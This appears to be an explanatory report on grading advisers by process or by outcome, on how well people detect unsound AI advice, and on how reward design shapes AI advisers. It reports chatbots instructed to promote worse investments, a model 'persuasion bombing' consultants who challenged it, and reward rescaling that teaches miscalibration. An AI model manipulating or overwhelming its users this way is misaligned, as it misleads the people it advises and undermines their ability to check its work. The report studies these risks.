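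People may also choose based on how they expect to judge their decisions later. Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, studied how much people would pay to secure outcomes that were already likely. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% is worth as much as raising it from 10% to 20% if the prize is the same. But people will probably succeed after paying for the first increase and fail after paying for the second. An adviser who wants to look back on good decisions might therefore put too much effort into projects that were already likely to succeed.

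### Competing with other advisers

Clients often judge an adviser against a rival, which can make a weaker adviser gamble. *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (2015) analyses contests in which the best average result wins. In one example, a competitor becomes more likely to win by switching to an action with a lower expected result but more variation. Suppose an adviser's best strategy averages 5 and a rival's averages 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. If results follow a normal distribution, the adviser has only about an 8% chance of finishing ahead. A worse strategy that averages 4, with a standard deviation of 4, raises that chance to about 23%. An adviser who is ahead has the opposite incentive, and may do best by copying the rival to protect the lead.

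Replacing advisers can also make the advice steadily worse. Suppose a client starts with an adviser who recommends G, which pays 11, 6 or 1 in the three states. A challenger who recommends B, which pays 0, 10 or 5, will look better two times out of three. If the client hires the challenger, a third adviser can beat B just as often with a lottery that pays 4, −1 or 9, and a fourth can beat that one just as often with 8, 3 or −2. The fourth lottery is G with 3 taken off every payoff. Anyone who drew from each lottery many times would see the average payoff fall from 6 to 5, then to 4 and 3, but a client who makes each strategic choice only once will usually see a better result after changing advisers.

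## Does grading the reasoning instead of the result improve human judgment?

If grading by results can push advisers towards worse advice, a client could promise to grade their reasoning instead. Psychologists study such promises as a form of accountability, which the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines as who must answer to whom for what, under what rules and with what consequences. People have process accountability when they expect to explain how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability when they expect to answer only for how it turned out. Process accountability has mostly worked better in laboratory experiments, though the effect may be small. But outcome accountability worked better in a ten-month experiment with 1,850 forecasters.

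### In the laboratory

Lerner and Tetlock concluded in an influential 1999 review that having to justify a judgment doesn't always improve it. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis that also covers later work, Sluga explains that the benefit depends on timing and on the audience. People think more self-critically if they know before forming a view that they will have to justify it, but don't know what the audience wants to hear. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it. If they form a view before learning that they must justify it, they put their effort into defending it.

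In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published an early comparison of process accountability, where people expect to explain their method, and outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for their results. Their subjects judged other people's attitudes, and gave more accurate probabilities under process accountability. But according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability also led people to use irrelevant information more often. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. They also suspected that it causes harmful stress, but the only study Sluga knew of that had measured stress found about the same amount in both conditions.

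The advantage seems to depend on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a quantity from several cues. In "elemental" tasks, each cue adds its own amount to the answer. In "configural" tasks, the effect of one cue depends on another. Process accountability improved judgments in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues explain that it helps people work out what each cue contributes, which is only useful if the contributions add up. Strategic questions often look configural. For example, a promising line of research may be worth little without a good laboratory to pursue it.

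When Sluga repeated the elemental task, process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence much weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to judge how toxic imaginary bugs were from pictures. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them, without knowing in advance which 20. On new bugs, this group's typical error was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50, against 5.5 for people who explained nothing. The data were more than five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In a second experiment, with 110 people and an elemental task, typical errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. The only effect of justifying a judgment was to make people less confident in it.

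However, Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy, so in effect they tested whether process accountability adds anything to a reward for good results. De Langhe and colleagues tested what happens when process accountability replaces outcome accountability. Van Rinsum (2020) comes closer to the foundation's problem by studying decisions about which projects to fund. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, he reports that a focus on process led to better decisions, but warns that it could overload people with unimportant details.

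*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) questions whether the laboratory results carry over to organisations. Experimenters rarely tell people what counts as a good process, so the safest course is to think hard and consider every side. Employers usually do tell them, which makes it safest to follow the rules. Experimenters also often promised the process group an interview about their thinking but offered the outcome group only a bonus, so some of the benefit may have come from being taken seriously. There doesn't seem to be a published meta-analysis comparing the two kinds of accountability, although Tetlock and two colleagues were preparing one on accountability in 2017.

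### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test, run in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research agency of the American intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could update their probabilities at any time and explain them in writing.

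Everyone took a 90-minute training course. The researchers then randomly told people that their scores would depend on accuracy alone, on process alone, or on both equally. They assured the process group that bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores.

Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating forecasts, clicking on news stories, including links in explanations, and writing substantial comments. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters rated each explanation from one to five, without seeing the probability or the writer's name.

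Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
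|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the right answer a probability of about 63% scores 0.277, and one who gives it about 59% scores 0.330. Among individual forecasters the difference was smaller, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it was not significant. The process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones, so an hour-long laboratory experiment would probably miss the difference.

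The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were usually more accurate, but the improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Process accountability therefore helped people share what they knew, even though it didn't improve their own forecasts.

Chang and colleagues accept that a different process score might have done better. The outcome group received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group received one every month and never learned exactly which activities counted. About 20% of the process group dropped out, compared with 15% of the outcome group. A sample letter to the process group in the study's *Appendix* also states, apparently by mistake, that its members will be judged on accuracy. If the researchers sent it in that form, they may have made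 the groups less distinct.

Another group of forecasters, who were not accountable for anything, scored 0.41. This is weak evidence for accountability in general, because the group also had no training or feedback and Chang and colleagues had not matched it well with the others.

### Does a good process score predict good results?

The training course taught a ten-item checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, with one piece of advice for each letter. A process grade for strategic advice would need to cover at least four things, and the checklist directly covers only two of them.

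| Part of the grade | Nearest items in CHAMPS KNOW | A question about the foundation's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | None | Did the adviser compare concentrating the money with spreading it? |
| Evidence sought | Hunt for information; Other perspectives | Did the adviser look for failed trials of the favoured approach? |
| Odds stated | Comparison classes; Mathematical and statistical models | How often have similar approaches succeeded? |
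| Values made explicit | None | Why is a new treatment worth 100 and a modest advance only 60? |

The gaps are understandable, because a forecaster doesn't have to choose between options or decide what matters. But they mean that even good evidence for this checklist would support only part of a process grade for strategy.

The checklist does predict accuracy to some extent. Forecasters reported using an average of 1.6 of its ten items per explanation, and in all three groups, those who reported using more were more accurate. Ratings of the explanations also predicted accuracy, with a correlation of −0.27 between a forecaster's ratings and errors. The ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, so a client who used them to choose between two forecasters would often choose the worse one.

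Among forecasters who reported using the same number of checklist items, the group rewarded for a good process was less accurate than the outcome group. The gap was about as large as the one associated with using two and a half fewer items per explanation. Perhaps conscientious people use more of the checklist, and rewarding others for using it doesn't make them conscientious. The evidence that the course works is also mixed. An earlier version improved accuracy, but in a side comparison in this study, trained and untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about equally well.

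The ratings also depended on length. The process group's explanations scored 0.17 points higher than the outcome group's, but the gap shrank to 0.01 after the researchers controlled for length and the number of checklist items used. The raters could not see which items a writer had ticked. Longer explanations may contain more useful information, but an adviser who learns that graders reward length can easily write more.

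### Pleasing the grader

People who expect to be graded on their process can earn a good grade by doing what everybody else does. If the advice fails, they can say they followed standard procedure. Patil and colleagues also describe "cosmetic compliance", in which, for example, school administrators pretend to use the best teaching methods while their pupils' results stagnate. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but not always for the better.

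Graders also have their own ideas about what good reasoning looks like. In an advertising agency, researchers may respect analysis and numbers, while creative staff prefer empathy and personal judgment. *Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated advertising meeting, warns that managers who have to justify themselves may favour the style of their own colleagues. This can make agreement between departments harder without improving the decision. So two honest graders could give the same advice very different marks, and an adviser who knows who the grader will be can write to suit them.

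The choice between process and outcome accountability can reflect prejudice. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which American managers tended to want strict outcome accountability for people they distrusted. Liberals favoured it for companies' compliance with equal opportunity law, and conservatives for state-school teachers. When managers learned that people had manipulated the results, they blamed the system if they trusted the group and the people if they did not.

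Intelligence agencies face an acute form of this problem. Critics blame them for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this pattern "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* and argue that it encourages symbolic gestures rather than real reform. They want agencies to adopt measures of accuracy that both political parties would trust.

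### When it pays to hide what the expert did

Evaluating an expert's process can harm clients even if the judge draws only correct conclusions. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed this with a model of an expert who cares only about looking capable.

Suppose a fund manager must choose between shares, which do well in a boom, and bonds, which do well in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and so are good and bad managers. A bad manager's private forecast is no better than a coin toss. A good manager's forecast is always right before a boom but is only a guess before a slump. Managers don't know which kind they are.

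If all managers follow their forecasts, they choose correctly five times out of eight. An investor who sees both what the manager bought and what happened would then reach these conclusions:

| Chance that the manager is good | After a boom | After a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Bought shares | 67% | 50% |
| Bought bonds | 0% | 50% |

A manager who privately forecasts a slump will be right two times out of three. Buying bonds gives an average reputation of (2/3 × 50%) + (1/3 × 0%) = 33%. Buying shares gives (2/3 × 50%) + (1/3 × 67%) = 56%, so the manager buys shares despite the forecast. Every manager does the same, so they are right only half the time, and the investor can't tell the good ones from the bad.

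If the investor sees only whether the fund did well, the manager does best by trying to succeed. Success raises the chance that the manager is good to 60%, while failure lowers it to 33%. (Prat gives 40%, but his assumptions imply 33%.) Managers follow their forecasts again and are right five times out of eight. The investor also learns something about their ability, even though she sees less. This does not contradict the informativeness principle, which assumes that a client can commit in advance to paying according to what she sees.

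Hiding the choice isn't always best. Suppose a good manager also recognises 80% of slumps. A manager who expects a slump then has an average reputation of 44% from buying bonds and 39% from buying shares, so following the forecast is better for the manager's reputation even though the investor sees both the choice and the result. But if the investor judges the manager before the result is known, buying shares gives a reputation of 55% and buying bonds 44%, so the manager buys shares whatever the forecast. Prat proved more generally that revealing the action is more dangerous when the judge is less likely to see the consequences. His example is a health reform whose provisions are public immediately but whose effects take years to appear.

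The model applies only if one choice looks much cleverer than the other. In the foundation's case, spotting a neglected approach might look cleverer than recommending an even split, so advisers would lean towards bold advice. Advice is also harder to hide than a fund's holdings, because the client has to hear it. Prat's investor sees what the manager did but not why, whereas an adviser who can share the private evidence in a form the client can check has less need to choose whatever looks clever.

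Hearing an explanation may not be enough to improve judgment, though. Prat cites a 1992 comparison suggesting that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Companies usually choose pension fund managers after hearing them explain their strategies, while ordinary investors in mutual funds look mainly at returns. The result fits his model, but pension funds and mutual funds differ in other ways too.

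### Combining the two

One response to these objections is to grade both the process and the outcome. In the forecasting tournament, individual forecasters graded on both were about as accurate as those graded only on outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters graded only on process. Some investment firms similarly limit the risks their staff may take and reward returns within those limits.

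Hybrids that grade both reasoning and results can also fail. Patil and colleagues point to research on teams in which people with two conflicting goals pursued one and neglected the other. Competing goals can also delay decisions. An adviser who expects to be graded on reasoning tomorrow and on results in five years will probably concentrate on the reasoning, or at least on making it look good.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Whether it is better to grade reasoning or results depends partly on which error would be worse. Process accountability makes most sense when a reliable method is already known, or when colleagues need to learn from each other's reasoning. According to Sluga's review, people do better under outcome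 accountability if the prescribed method is wrong for the task. Outcome accountability also needs plenty of cases with clear and fairly quick results, so that people can learn what works. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on very random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

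Strategic advice meets few of these conditions. The tournament's forecasters could learn from more than a hundred questions in ten months, while the foundation's board will see one result in five years. That favours process evaluation, but nobody has a proven method for choosing between research approaches either, and slow results made conformity attractive in Prat's model.

Process accountability may be more useful for the people who judge advice. In *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, Silva and Simões asked 251 people to judge someone else's ethically dubious decision. Those who were accountable for how they reached their judgment were harsher on the decision than the others were, but only when it had turned out well. They were judging ethics rather than competence, so the result may not apply to strategic advice. But it suggests the foundation's board might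 be less impressed by a lucky success if its members had to explain how they judged the advice.

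## Can people spot unsound AI advice by reading the argument for it?

The foundation's board will have to accept or reject its AI system's next recommendation years before any trial has results, and will have little except the system's argument to judge it by. People who read AI advice seem poor at telling whether it is sound. In the cleanest experiment on this question, 87% of people followed a chatbot's recommendation when it promoted the better of two investments, and 66% did when it promoted the worse one.

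Experiments support the claims that AI advice persuades people and that it does so even when it is wrong. Much less evidence supports a third claim, that AI advice is more persuasive when it is wrong than when it is right. Commentators often fail to distinguish these claims.

### Two index funds and a biased chatbot

The investment experiment comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 tokens to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 tokens and 3%. If *x* is the amount invested each period, the investor's final sum is proportional to

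(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who invests 100 tokens gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 from B. Someone who invests 45 gets 39.1 from A and 37.8 from B. A is better below about 67 tokens, and B is better above that. The index multiplies both sums equally, so the worse fund pays less whatever the index does. A lucky draw therefore cannot make the worse choice look good, as it could in Loewenfeld's lotteries.

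The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount invested and told it to promote one provider, picked at random, but they gave it no arguments to use. They also asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, in 1,000 separate trials, and it answered correctly 99% of the time. In a second version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and each investor knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. In two other versions, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.

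Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many chose it after talking to an adviser.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| The bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than lay people in both directions. Their lead over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional.

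Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but its influence was about the same. They cite Salvi and colleagues, who similarly found that disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's power to sell sponsored products. However, investors knew only that the bank had an interest in their choice, not which fund it wanted them to choose, so they could not simply discount the chatbot's advice.

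Nor did competence protect people. Among investors who had put in at least 67 tokens, 88% chose correctly without advice. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund to such people, only 48% did. (Some of the 88% may have been lucky, since anyone who simply picked the lower percentage fee would have been right.)

These figures give a rough idea of how much the board should infer from finding an argument convincing. Suppose an investor thinks the neutral chatbot is equally likely to promote either fund. If she ends up agreeing with it, the chance that it promoted the better fund rises from 50% to only 57%. If she ends up disagreeing, the chance falls to 27%, so disagreement was much stronger evidence than agreement. Agreement was even slightly weaker evidence than one successful trial, which raised the board's confidence from 50% to 60%. This was not peculiar to AI, because agreeing with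 a financial professional also raised the chance to 57%.

On balance, hearing the argument didn't make investors better at choosing between funds. If a chatbot promoted each fund half the time, about 61% of investors would end up with the better one, compared with 64% of those who had no advice. That difference could easily be chance. On these figures, the chatbot helps people if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. Whether the board should listen to its AI system therefore depends mainly on how often the system is right, which the board had hoped to learn from reading the argument.

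The stakes in this experiment were tiny. Judging by the fees and the expected growth of the index, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than nine pence on average. Most investors sent the adviser a single message, and a board with $80 million to spend would surely ask more questions. But an investor could have worked out which fund to choose in a minute with a calculator, and no such calculation exists for choosing between research approaches.

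It is unclear why the chatbots beat the lay people. They wrote longer messages and mentioned fees somewhat more often (in 91% of conversations, against 81% for all the human advisers), but differences in argument and style did not explain the gap. Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale. The AI averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7, and adjusting for this score reduced the AI's lead from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. But GPT-5 mini had also written the AI's half of the conversations, and may give higher ratings to its own style.

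Another experiment found the same pattern with quiz questions. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for right or wrong answers. It persuaded quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did. The quiz takers' scores rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones.

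### Is AI advice more persuasive when it is wrong?

At first sight, the fund experiment suggests that bad advice can be as persuasive as good advice. The neutral chatbot moved choices by 29 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund and by 24 when it promoted the better one.

But most investors would have chosen the better fund anyway, so a chatbot promoting it had fewer people to persuade. On balance, it persuaded about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund persuaded about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one. Good advice multiplied the odds that an investor would choose the promoted fund by 3.9, and bad advice by 3.3. The chatbot was roughly as persuasive either way, and if anything a little more so when it promoted the better fund.

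People who make the stronger claim usually rely on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of over 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

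This finding compares ways of setting up a model, so it doesn't show that a false claim persuades better than a true one. A model that puts more facts in its answers will probably get more of them wrong, and readers may be responding to the number of facts. Political questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiments could not measure how often people ended up with the wrong view, as the fund experiment could. They do suggest that a client who picks the most persuasive of several AI advisers may be picking one of the less accurate.

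### What questioning the model achieves

A client who doubts a human consultant's plan will normally ask questions about it. This works partly because people with weak arguments tend to hesitate, concede points or contradict themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study in which management consultants questioned a language model they were using to recommend strategic business decisions.

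*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper, reports a study of 244 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. When consultants challenged the model's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the consultant's emotions. It also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". One of them, Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to the practice of having a person check an AI system's output.

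That conclusion seems too strong. Arguing harder is reasonable when the analysis is right and the consultant has misunderstood it. The important comparison is between the model's replies when it was right and when it was wrong. If it defended both kinds of analysis equally vigorously, the consultant couldn't tell from its replies which kind she was reading. A change in the model's rhetoric also doesn't show by itself how many consultants gave way. And a consultant can check a recommendation in other ways, such as redoing the calculation or showing it to a colleague.

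Still, the study identifies a real problem with cross-examination. The foundation's board might put twenty objections to its AI system and get a fluent answer to each. Such answers from a human adviser would suggest months of thought about the problem. But a language model can answer almost any objection fluently in seconds, even when it is defending a plan it would have argued against if the board had asked it to. Models that give in to every objection would be no more useful, because they would abandon good plans as readily as bad ones.

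People sometimes accept an AI system's mistakes even when no argument comes with them. In a preregistered experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with deliberately inaccurate marks, which the experts could revise. They randomly made each mark too harsh or too lenient and labelled it as coming from a person or an AI system. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were significantly more likely to accept a mark that was too harsh if they believed an AI system had given it.

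Only the label differed, so better arguments cannot explain this result. The experts may have assumed that a machine had applied the marking scheme consistently, or felt less responsible for correcting it. For either reason, if the foundation's AI system scored one of the five rejected approaches too harshly, the board might let the score stand. It would then never learn what that approach could have achieved.

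### The same strategy for every company

An argument can also be convincing and tailored to the client throughout, even when any client would have received the same recommendation. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and other models on seven common business dilemmas. Whatever kind of company they were advising, the models mostly favoured standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term thinking.

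The researchers prompted the models tens of thousands of times, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*. Describing the company in detail reduced the bias only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the research. The summary also advises managers to be suspicious when a model recommends a mix of both strategies.

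Advice that hardly varies from company to company gives a manager little information. Suppose a model recommends standing out to 95% of the companies that would benefit from it and to 90% of those that would do better by cutting prices. A manager who thought the two strategies equally promising should become only 51% confident in standing out after getting that recommendation, which nearly meets Holmstrom's condition for worthless evidence. But she sees only her own report, which is full of details about her company, and would have to read other companies' reports to notice the pattern.

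Uniform advice can be good advice. Doctors tell every smoker to stop, and perhaps most companies should think further ahead. To show that the models were wrong, a researcher would need to know which companies should have ignored the fashion, and here again the right answers aren't known. Human consultants follow fashions too. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the models' advice responds too little to the facts than that it is worse than a human consultant's.

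*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for research. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their research proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. What researchers publish is only a rough guide to what they should have worked on. But a foundation's board, whose members are rarely specialists, will mostly discuss broad directions, where these models look best.

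### Do experts agree about a good proposal?

The board could hire specialists to read the argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do, and also measured how often the researchers agree with each other.

Baig and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions about how to make AI systems safer. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the answers to each question, scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare one pair's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the first pair's discussion.

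| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement with the other pair, before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

When researchers read AI-written proposals in their own field, they agreed on which they preferred hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and discussing the proposals did not increase agreement overall. Only those who were strongly confident after the discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, and they made fewer than one in five of the comparisons.

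Two features of the study probably lowered agreement. One model wrote all the proposals using the same method, so many of them may have been about equally good. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models also had too few resources. A foundation making an $80 million decision could give its specialists several weeks.

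Baig and colleagues tested the models on 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's ranking 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was distinguishable from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

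Even Fable 5's score of 60% could be luck. The test covered 19 models, and if each had guessed at random on every pair, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored that high. Other results suggest that the score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% when Fable 5 was allowed to reason for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

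A board could easily make some of the same mistakes as the models. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved their scores on such pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. A foundation that asks "Which approach should get most of the money?" may likewise prefer a report that answers directly to one that explains why no approach should.

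A test like this measures agreement with experts, and experts can share a mistake. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which one in each pair was more useful. So a low score could mean a model has poor judgment, or that it disagrees with the researchers for good reasons. The 77% should not count as a measure of the truth, because most of the researchers agreed so little with each other.

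### Write-ups and results

A board that reads only an argument also has to trust its description of the evidence. The foundation's AI system may overstate how conclusive the published trials of the approach it recommends are, and a board member who doesn't look up the trials has nothing to check that description against.

Advice from an AI with a strong general record still needs checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

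But models can do very well at research decisions when they are scored on results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose and interpreted the experiments, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them. Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, using 24 experts in all and at least two per problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even at the low end the model was more efficient.

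Models may choose experiments better than experts, yet fail to recognise the proposals experts like, because the tasks differ. Sherburn's models had a fixed problem and saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so they could recover from a bad guess. Judging the proposals in *TASTE* also involved deciding which problem was worth working on, and the models saw no results. The foundation's choice between six approaches is much more like judging the proposals in *TASTE*. Alternatively, the experts' preferences may be a poor guide to what works, in which case the models' low scores on *TASTE* are only weak evidence of poor judgement.

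### Judging without a perfect check

Ozzie Gooen, who works on tools for forecasting and estimation, has argued that people can assess strategic ability without perfect checks. This seems right but limited. Employers choose executives and governments choose generals without knowing the right answer, and few people think drawing lots would work as well. A check is useful if it does better than chance, and several of the checks described here do. For example, strongly confident researchers agreed with colleagues who hadn't heard their discussion, and investors who remained unconvinced by the chatbot were usually right.

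AI arguments can also make people much more accurate. Investors who put in 66 tokens or less found the choice of fund hard, and only 28% chose the better fund without advice. That rose to 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and 86% when the bank's chatbot did. A board that ignored AI advice because a clever argument might mislead it would give up benefits like these. If an AI system were right about 80% of the time and as persuasive as the neutral chatbot, about 77% of all investors would choose the better fund, compared with 64% without advice.

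It is harder to show that people add much by checking an AI system's work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) compared groups that were trying to establish whether published social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, which suggests that human judgment contributed something, but they did no better than people working without AI. Reproducing a published result is also easier to check than a strategy, because the data and the original answer are available.

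Gooen's argument is most persuasive where a client can combine several weak checks. In the fund experiment, one convinced reader raised the chance that the neutral chatbot had promoted the better fund from 50% to 57%. If five readers were all convinced, each for different reasons, the chance would be about 81%. But five board members who have read the same report have seen the same selection of evidence, in the same order and with the same emphasis, so whatever misled one of them has probably misled the others. Their unanimous approval might be only slightly stronger evidence than one member's approval. Their opinions would be closer to independent if each had studied the published trials before seeing the AI system's report.

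## What does an AI adviser learn when it is trained on results or on approval?

What developers reward during training partly determines whether an AI adviser's arguments are usually sound or usually just convincing. A model rewarded for results can learn to give good advice even though luck affects every result, but it needs a great many cases and a reward that reflects how much the client won or lost. Rewarding approval lets a model learn from a plan before anyone carries it out, but the model also learns the approver's mistakes.

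Training on results and training on approval are both forms of reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a task, and each answer receives a score, called the reward. A program then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to produce whatever kind of answer earns the most reward, whether or not the developers intended it. In outcome-based training, the reward depends on what happened after the answer, while in process-based training it depends on how a judge rates the reasoning or the plan. The judge, which researchers call the overseer, can be a person or another AI system.

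### Luck averages out if the reward is the payoff

Suppose a developer could train an adviser on many copies of the foundation's choice, with the same odds as before, so that spreading the money has the higher expected payoff, 36 to 30. In any single case, luck outweighs that difference. After ten tries of each choice, the worse one would have the higher average payoff about a third of the time. After 100 tries of each, that would fall to about 13% of the time, and after 1,000, to about once in 4,000. Good luck in some cases cancels bad luck in others, so a model trained on enough payoffs would learn to recommend spreading the money.

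This fails if the reward is simply 1 when the advice did better than the alternative and 0 when it did not. In Loewenfeld's lotteries, the worse choice pays more in two states out of three, so advice to take it would receive an average reward of two thirds. Adding cases would make the training favor the worse choice more reliably. That choice would have paid more in most of the cases about 74% of the time with three cases, and almost always with a hundred.

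The harm comes from discarding the size of the win or loss, not from comparing the two payoffs. The worse lottery pays 4 more than the better one in two of the states and 11 less in the third, so a reward equal to the difference would average −1 and teach the model to avoid the worse lottery. A company that recorded only a yes or no when it asked clients whether they were glad they took the advice might cause the same problem.

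A related distortion has appeared in forecasting models. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied a popular training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division causes the distortion.

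Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts it three times, at 70%, 80% and 90%. Let the reward be minus the squared error. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. If it doesn't, they are −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, which are about four times as spread out. Dividing each set of rewards by its spread therefore greatly shrinks the penalty for a confident miss relative to the reward for a confident hit.

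| Forecast | Average reward | Average after GRPO's rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.16 |
| 90% | −0.25 | +0.40 |

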